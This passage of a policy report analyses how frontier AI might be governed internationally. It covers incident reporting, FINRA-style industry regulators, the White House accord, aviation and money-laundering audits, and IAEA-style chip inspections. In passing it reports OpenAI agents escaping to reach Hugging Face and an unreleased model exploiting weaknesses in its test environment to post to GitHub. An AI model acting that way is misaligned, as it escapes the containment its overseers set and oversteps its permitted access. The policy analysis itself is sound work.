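Neither side has said which incidents would trigger a warning or what a warning would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda, suggests that Chinese negotiators see the same gap. It lists what remains to be settled: what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report.

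The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl disaster two days after the explosion, once Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Within five months states had adopted a convention that requires a government to warn others of any accident that might send significant radiation across a border. That threshold is fairly clear, and neighbours can detect a breach with their own instruments. An AI accident may leave no comparable trace abroad, so a government could stay silent with much less fear of being found out.

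The United States and China held the first exchange in their AI dialogue in September during trade consultations, under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next meeting, but by early December no public report had confirmed that it took place.

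Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This principle covers the use of weapons, but doesn't settle who would take calls after an accident.

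Trump has also set limits on what the United States will share. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said in September, arguing that a country in the lead has no reason to (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His position leaves room for the channel, because a warning need not reveal how a model works. There is much less room for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent also expects, because a rival can learn how to draw out a dangerous capability from a good test for it.

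### The scientists' call for a registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, called for an international body to oversee incident reporting and containment for AI with advanced cyber skills. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that the signatories also want developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning on computers with no connection to outside networks. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient, and the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September has no formal means of enforcement.

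An air gap would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. But a developer cannot fully learn how an agent behaves on the live internet without connecting it, and eventually has to connect it to sell it. An air-gap rule would therefore give developers time to run safer tests before connecting the agent.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, he thinks the recent incidents point mainly to engineering errors and not to a threat to humanity's survival. He may well be right about the incidents. But engineers prevent repeated errors by building stronger containment and studying other people's failures, which is most of what the letter proposes. His objection counts against citing the Hugging Face attack as proof that AI could wipe out humanity, but it is a weak reason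 to do without a registry.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave a different reason to doubt the need for a new body: she said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving their riskiest models. But its exemption for testing before release may exclude escapes like that of OpenAI's agents, and incidents that don't affect Europe may never be reported to the EU.

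A registry can miss incidents because the developer is often the only one who knows about them. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but outsiders can't see a fault that stays inside a company's servers. National laws could require developers to report such faults and protect employees who report them when their employer won't. Without those laws, and without someone entitled to check the logs, the registry would hold only the incidents that companies chose to disclose or that outsiders happened to notice.

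## Letting an industry-funded body set rules under government supervision

A government that wants outsiders to check AI companies' models and logs can have a body funded by the industry employ the inspectors. American stockbrokers fund such a body, called a self-regulatory organisation, which makes and enforces rules for them under a government agency's supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Since then the leading companies have planned a body that the government would not supervise and signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

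### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 registered individuals.

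FINRA drafts a rule, often with advice from committees of members, and asks firms and investors for comments. It then files the rule with the SEC. Nearly all FINRA rules need the SEC's approval. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to decide, but it can extend this to 240 days.

FINRA members pay annual fees based on their revenue and number of registered staff, plus a fee on trades. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) forecasts operating revenues of $1,623 million and operating expenses of $1,224 million. FINRA also files its fees with the SEC, so a firm cannot negotiate its fees after an unfavorable examination.

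At the end of 2025 FINRA had about 3,700 employees, 500 fewer than a year earlier. FINRA reports that during the year they examined firms chosen by risk 970 times and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause. FINRA imposed $77.6 million in fines, ordered firms to repay customers $17.1 million, barred 187 people from the industry, suspended four firms and expelled one. It keeps fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets salaries, so examiners gain nothing by imposing them.

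Expulsion is FINRA's heaviest penalty, because firms that are required to be members cannot operate once expelled. The SEC examines FINRA and can review its penalties. American law allows a private regulator only if a public one has final authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

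### What Hassabis proposed

A month before Hassabis published his plan, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He has since given up running Google's AI work and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

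Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA and funded mostly by the industry.

1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passed the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Models below them, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
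2. The developer would voluntarily share the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test it for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, for attempts to get around safeguards and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security. Companies would advise on the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones of its own, so that developers could not train models to pass them.
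4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
5. Developers would work with the body to fix critical faults found after release. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

A threshold based on capability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, but the developer will usually run the benchmarks that determine whether the rules apply. Hassabis also asks companies to hand over their models "up to" 30 days before release, so a company that did so two days before release would still comply.

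The larger gap in Hassabis's plan is that its requirements are tied to a model's release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding weaknesses in its test environment so that it could post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Under the plan, OpenAI would not yet have had to show that model to anyone.

Hassabis says little about how an American body would become an international one. Companies anywhere would have to pass its tests to reach American customers, and he hopes other countries would then agree on shared standards. He does not propose a treaty or offer other governments seats on the board.

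### What the companies and the White House did next

The plan was popular at first. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed it, and even David Sacks, who later attacked Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation. By late July the White House was reviewing a version that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop, in which the SEC would supervise the body.

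A draft executive order then stalled for lack of support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Even a signed order would have been unlikely to reproduce FINRA, because Congress made membership compulsory for brokers and would probably have to do the same for AI developers.

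On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the three companies were going ahead on their own with plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. 李 adds that the working group had not decided on membership rules, or on whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group expected Meta and many open-weight developers to fall outside the first round of evaluations.

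The Authority remains a plan. It has a name and a list of possible leaders, but some people on the list had not yet been approached in September, and the companies had announced no launch by early December.

The White House accord does exist. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the text runs to a single page. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out what each company promised:

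- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

These promises cover more than Hassabis's tests because they apply to training as well as release, but they have much less force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee it. But the accord contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A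 company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still comply with the accord.

The administration added dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the January date. The dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, though there is still no penalty for missing one.

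The Authority could fill one gap in the accord by certifying auditors, but the companies are due to hire their auditors before the Authority is likely to exist.

### Expertise, speed and money

A private body can attract people whom governments struggle to hire. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. An industry-funded body could pay market salaries and would have no reason to turn away people with experience at a leading company.

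That experience also creates a conflict, since examiners may hope to return to the company they are examining. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose scholarships in exchange for service, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a profession in its own right. Nguyen and Duffy work at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American research institute, and Tabassi at Brookings.

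The clearest advantage of an industry-funded body is money. A levy of 0.2 per cent on OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026 would raise $100 million, ten times the American centre's annual budget. Evaluators need money on this scale because they also have to pay for compute.

Speed is a more doubtful benefit. Hassabis wants the tests updated every quarter, far faster than a legislature could update them. But if an agency had to approve each update as the SEC approves FINRA's rules, a new test could take 240 days to take effect. The agency could avoid this delay by approving the thresholds and the procedure for changing tests, and leaving the tests to the body.

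Even a quick test shows only how a model performs on the day it is run. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want the body to certify a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of scores, and to say plainly that its early findings are provisional.

### Members who pay their own examiner

Whistleblowers and Senator Elizabeth Warren have accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it, Kahn reports.

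Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that at least 13 brokerages deserved to be labeled "restricted" in the first year FINRA could apply that label to risky firms, but FINRA applied it to none. SLCG has an interest in the matter because it advises law firms in securities disputes, but FINRA's failure to label a single firm is still hard to dismiss.

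InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Over the same period, FINRA's fines rose by $11.6 million. The drop in cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA has become more reluctant to act against them.

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI examiner to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is only partly fair to FINRA, because a company that wanted a better credit rating could switch to another agency, but brokers can't switch from FINRA to a competitor. FINRA's public governors also outnumber its industry governors, and Hassabis wants an independent majority on his board too. Nguyen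 and colleagues warn that such majorities can weaken over time as public members acquire conflicts of interest.

An AI body would be more vulnerable than FINRA to a member leaving. FINRA has 3,200 members and can easily withstand losing one. If three companies funded the Authority equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funders outside the industry pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, that companies pay for shared testing tools, and that independent institutions with a record of public service evaluate the models. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

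This is a better design than a majority of independent directors, because it protects the definitions even if the board weakens. But the plan does not identify who would supply the neutral money. Taxpayers are the obvious source, but part of the original appeal was sparing them the cost. Yoshua Bengio's requests are simpler. He wants a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies meet them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also wants independent standards and audits, but fears that the White House would control a government regulator. Giving the supervision to an agency with some legal independence from the president would be a better response to that concern than having no supervisor.

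### Rivals who agree to slow down

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Whether they would legally be a cartel depends on what they agree to do.

A shared safety test carries fairly little legal risk, because American courts normally weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to slow down is riskier because it limits what rivals produce, and courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. OpenAI already wants its rivals to accept common limits on capability, and Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* quotes Sam Altman's hope that developers "can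 agree as a field" to them. OpenAI may lawfully adopt such a limit alone, but the legal danger begins when its competitors promise to do the same.

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show that whether competition law applies to an industry body's rules can depend on government supervision. In the first, the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. The Court held in 1963 that competition law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC authority over the rates and the SEC was using it.

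A slowdown that an agency supervised under an act of Congress would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court, but one that the Authority's members arranged among themselves would lack that protection. By going ahead without federal oversight, the companies have given up the best legal defence for a slowdown, which is the most powerful tool in Hassabis's plan. Congress could instead pass a narrow antitrust exemption, as Amodei wants, but it would not bind the European Union, which has its own competition law.

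Companies can also break the law by using standards to shut out a competitor. American makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from competition law. Developers of open-weight models fear that the Authority's rules could shut them out in a similar way. For example, a rule that a company must be able to withdraw a faulty model would exclude them all, because nobody can recall published weights. The danger might justify such a rule, but the companies that gain from it should not be the only ones to vote on it. Hassabis would give open-source developers seats on his board.

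### One country's body and everyone else's rules

Access to the American market would give Hassabis's body influence abroad. Kahn compares the body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many foreign regulators rely on when they approve medicines. He notes that the comparison is limited because a government that builds a model for its own army has no need to sell it in the United States.

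Hassabis also does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* observes. A Chinese company could publish a model's weights in China, and Americans could download them. American law could stop cloud companies from offering the model, but it would do little about private copies.

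Friendly governments may also object. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funds for assessing effects on rights such as privacy. The governments of Kenya and Barbados would still have no seats unless "allied" were defined broadly.

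Foreign seats would make security harder, because the body would hold secrets and its early access to every leading model would attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish a general rating, give the company the confidential findings and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. Allied governments could then vote on the standards without seeing the most sensitive results, though they would have to trust the Americans who did.

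Brookings would start with the G7 instead of one country. It wants the standards enforced much like the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, which national regulators apply. It would also extend the standards to business conduct, such as whether smaller developers can obtain computing power. Conduct standards would partly answer the charge that the body would act as a cartel, but they would take longer to negotiate than a safety test.

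### Telling a regulator from a trade association

A trade association can publish standards, run tests and criticise its members, but a supervised regulator can also impose measures on members against their will. The table lists the powers that distinguish the two. Hassabis's column assumes that his tests have become compulsory.

| Power or safeguard | FINRA | Hassabis's body | The Authority as planned |
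|---|---|---|---|
| Companies need its approval to do business | Yes, through membership | Yes, to deploy a frontier model in the US | No |
| Members must pay fees they cannot bargain over | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| A government agency approves its rules | Yes, the SEC | Federal oversight, details open | No |
| It can examine a member against the member's wishes | Yes | Only before release | Not specified; it may not test at all |
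| It can punish a breach | Fines, suspension, expulsion | It can withhold a pass | Not specified |
| A public body can review its decisions | Yes, the SEC and then the courts | Not specified | No special review |
| Independent members have a majority on the board | Yes | Yes | Not specified |

The plans reported so far do not guarantee the Authority any of these powers or safeguards. It would be a trade association with unusually important members, like the Frontier Model Forum, to which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong. The Authority's technical work could still be useful, since a legislature could write a good test into law. But a foreign regulator should treat its certificate as a company's own evidence until Congress makes participation compulsory and puts a public agency in charge of the rules.

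## Certifying countries and inspecting companies

Governments that don't trust another country's regulator to judge its own companies can ask an international organisation to check. The organisation can audit each country's regulator, as a UN agency does in civil aviation, or send inspectors into facilities, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Audits are cheaper and governments accept them more readily, but inspections provide better evidence when a government itself may want to cheat.

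### How aviation audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sets minimum safety standards and audits the national authorities that inspect airlines, but doesn't inspect airlines itself. Its auditors ask each authority standard questions about the eight elements of safety oversight described in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The elements include an adequate aviation law, an authority with enough money, qualified technical staff, continuing checks on licence holders, and a procedure for fixing the problems those checks reveal. Every question an authority can't answer with evidence lowers the country's score.

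The countries that ICAO audited between 2022 and 2024 scored about 69 per cent on average. They did worst at fixing safety problems (57 per cent), followed by continuing checks and staff qualifications (63 per cent each). A government can pass a law in a few months but needs years to train people to enforce it. An audit of countries' AI oversight that covered only laws would miss the work that countries find hardest.

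The audit itself is fairly quick. South Africa's took 12 days in 2023 (IOL, 2023). The law firm Deneys reports that the country then corrected faults and raised its score from 91 per cent to a preliminary 95 per cent by April 2026.

ICAO cannot punish a country that scores badly, but other governments can limit its airlines' flights. The FAA assesses foreign aviation authorities and publishes the results, placing countries that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 1 country can fly to the United States and sell seats on American partners' flights without limitation, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024).

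When Costa Rica lost its Category 1 rating in 2019, its airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. This is milder than closing airspace, but it still puts pressure on a government, because Costa Rica's airlines need American airports far more than Americans need those airlines. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) also lists six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority in Category 2. Small countries can save money by sharing a regulator, but they still have to staff it properly.

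### How money-laundering lists work

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Assessors from other countries compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They also judge how well the country's authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money.

The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. A country on the "grey list" has agreed to a plan for correcting them. The FATF asks governments to require extra checks on financial dealings with a country on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. Banks do much of the enforcing. They may question or refuse a payment from a listed country, which also hurts honest importers and families who depend on money from relatives abroad.

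The FATF's lists can change what governments do. It put Pakistan on its grey list in 2018, and Pakistan had to complete 34 tasks before it came off the list in 2022. The FATF does this without a founding treaty or the power to impose fines, so a similar body for AI could start work without waiting for states to ratify a treaty.

### Certifying AI regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies these models to AI. It proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. The process would have four steps.

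1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the law and the regulator's performance, and certifies the country if both are adequate.
4. Certified countries refuse AI products from uncertified ones and may also withhold advanced chips from them.

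The standards could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Companies that train large models would also need a company licence, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a site licence. Data-centre operators would have to account for their chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report any frontier training.

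Members would enforce the plan by limiting trade with uncertified countries. A country that imposes such limits loses business, so each would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the limits a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. They cite research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. But the arrangement could break down if an important market left, because the other members would have to cut off trade with it or give up the rule.

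The limits on imports would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car with an uncertified model. Limits on aircraft are easier to enforce because an airport can turn an aircraft away. Governments could block AI services that companies sell openly, as the EU can already. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical goods, but other countries cannot withhold American chips from the United States. The plan would therefore put much more pressure on a small country with lax rules than on the United States, where most frontier developers work.

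The plan is useful to small countries because a government without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to penalise them. Kenya could then regulate a data centre without first building an agency like Britain's. Two of the plan's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from uniform rules but would also need the licences.

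### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA inspects facilities directly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify that none of it goes into bombs. These verification measures are called safeguards.

Inspectors start by checking a plant's records of its nuclear material. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 512 kg, 8 kg are unaccounted for, which is the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. The cause may be a measuring error, so the inspectors investigate before they accuse anyone. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They also analyse dust for traces of secret work and study satellite images.

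If a state breaks its obligations, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. This can take years, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant became public in August 2002, the board reported Iran in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December.

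The agency also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities. The agency has since assessed each state as a whole, using many sources of information, including foreign intelligence.

### An inspectorate for data centres

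Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would both promote and police frontier AI. The declarations would cover planned frontier training runs, the security of developers' facilities, large data centres and large cloud-computing jobs for foreign customers. Chip makers and sellers would report every transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start the registry.

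Checks would become more intrusive over time. At first the agency would compare what companies publish with what they promised. Later it could send coded challenges over the internet to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the agency would get this signal without seeing the company's work. Finally, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and check randomly selected racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

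The reward for joining would be access to chips. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states that lack IAEA safeguards, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same kind of rule to exports of large quantities of advanced AI chips. Only a few governments would need to actively support the agreement, because the companies that control the chip supply chain are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

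Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not buy a large stock, leave the agreement and remain competitive for long. Nuclear material stays useful for longer, and North Korea kept its plutonium after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling and gives countries a reason to develop their own. States could also resent being divided into those allowed the chips and those denied them, as they resent the NPT's division over nuclear weapons. The larger problem is that the agency, as Belfield expects it, would consist of American allies and exclude China. It could reassure those allies about one another but would not slow the race with China.

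### What random inspections can find

Suppose member states declare 200 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 50 at random each year. If the inspectors always recognise a breach, their chance of finding the violator in a given year is 50 ÷ 200, or 25 per cent. In the race game described earlier, a penalty of 4 deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 25 per cent, so 50 inspections a year would be just too few.

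With five violators, the inspectors are much more likely to find at least one. The chance that the first violator is among the 150 unvisited sites is 150/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also unvisited is 149/199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is therefore

150/200 × 149/199 × 148/198 × 147/197 × 146/196 ≈ 0.23,

which leaves a chance of about 77 per cent of catching at least one. Time also helps. If a single violator carries on for four years and the inspectors draw a new sample each year, they find it with a probability of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent.

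But real inspectors miss some breaches. If they recognised only 60 per cent of them, the 25 per cent chance would fall to 15 per cent. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work and that the people showing them around are who they say they are.

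The calculation applies only to declared sites. If the violation happens at an undeclared 201st data centre, inspectors will not find it even if they visit all 200 declared ones. A government that plans to cheat will prefer an undeclared site, as Iraq's did. Inspecting the declared sites is still useful because it forces cheats to build a secret one, which costs money and leaves traces.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000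 chips could escape notice if its owner deliberately hides it.

A cluster at the lower end of that range could train a substantial model. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

Sales records can narrow the search for advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A registry would therefore work much better for new chips than for those already sold.

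### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter most to inspectors, because they are physical objects that can be counted and few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. In a crisis, governments could halt production. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement may be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if negotiators concentrate on chips and develop verification methods early.

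The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for the AI models that chips are used to train. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a thief can copy a stolen model any number of times. Controls on chips can make the next model harder to train, but they cannot recall weights already on the internet. Chips are also harder to find than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive.

Another difference is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear programmes. Companies can challenge an inspection in court or lobby against it, so inspectors would need a right of entry in each country's own law, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

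A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers become more efficient, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and an agency that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would miss it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. This is sensible, but each reduction extends the rules to smaller data centres, which are the hardest to find.

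The IAEA has also never done the job that an AI agency would need to do. Its inspections under the NPT verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. In AI, the most important data centres are in the United States and China, so an agency with the same exemption would miss most of the danger.

Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because it provides concepts and warnings as well as models to copy. Iraq's secret programme may be the most useful warning for someone designing an inspection system, because the inspectors were working as intended and still missed it.

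### Protecting companies' secrets

Inspectors who can recognise a forbidden training run can also learn how a company trains its models. Fear of exposing trade secrets has blocked agreements before. In the 1990s it led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons deals with the same worry in chemical plants. Its inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. Members can also demand an inspection of any site they suspect, declared or not. During such a visit, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a banned substance, so that inspectors don't learn what else it contains. If the host withholds something,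 it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. No member demanded such an inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another openly even when the rules protect secrets.

Some of these methods would work in a data centre, where inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check monitoring equipment with the screens turned off. But evaluators have to work with the model itself to judge whether it is dangerous.

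Trager and colleagues propose keeping most secrets within each country by having national regulators examine the companies and the international organisation examine the regulators. However, the organisation would need to know about the latest methods to keep its standards up to date. They suggest it could handle this information as the IAEA handles intelligence from governments, by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks. They expect leading states will still withhold some of it.

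### Which checks are ready

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its limits on chip exports. They think the same checks could later support an international agreement. The table gives their ratings for six of the checks.

| Check | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the data centre | Yes | High | High |
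| Staff carry a camera around on an auditor's instructions | Partly | Medium | Moderate |
| The owner must send in randomly chosen chips at short notice | No | High | Moderate |
| Servers measure how quickly a chip replies | No | High | Low |
| Auditors check how much computing a cloud company gives each customer | No | Medium | Moderate |
| The seller compares the buyer's stated purpose with its business | Partly | Low | Low |

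Measuring reply times is the most promising of the new methods because it is cheap and reveals nothing about a company's work. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that checking the location of chips would cost less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

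A slow reply proves little, because a roundabout network route also causes delay. An attacker who controls the servers can fake the measurements. The method also works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it cannot detect theft from a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using it as a first alarm and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as currently deployable, though labour-intensive. It also cites work by Brundage and colleagues, who find that the highest level of assurance, which would detect active deception by a company, is not yet feasible.

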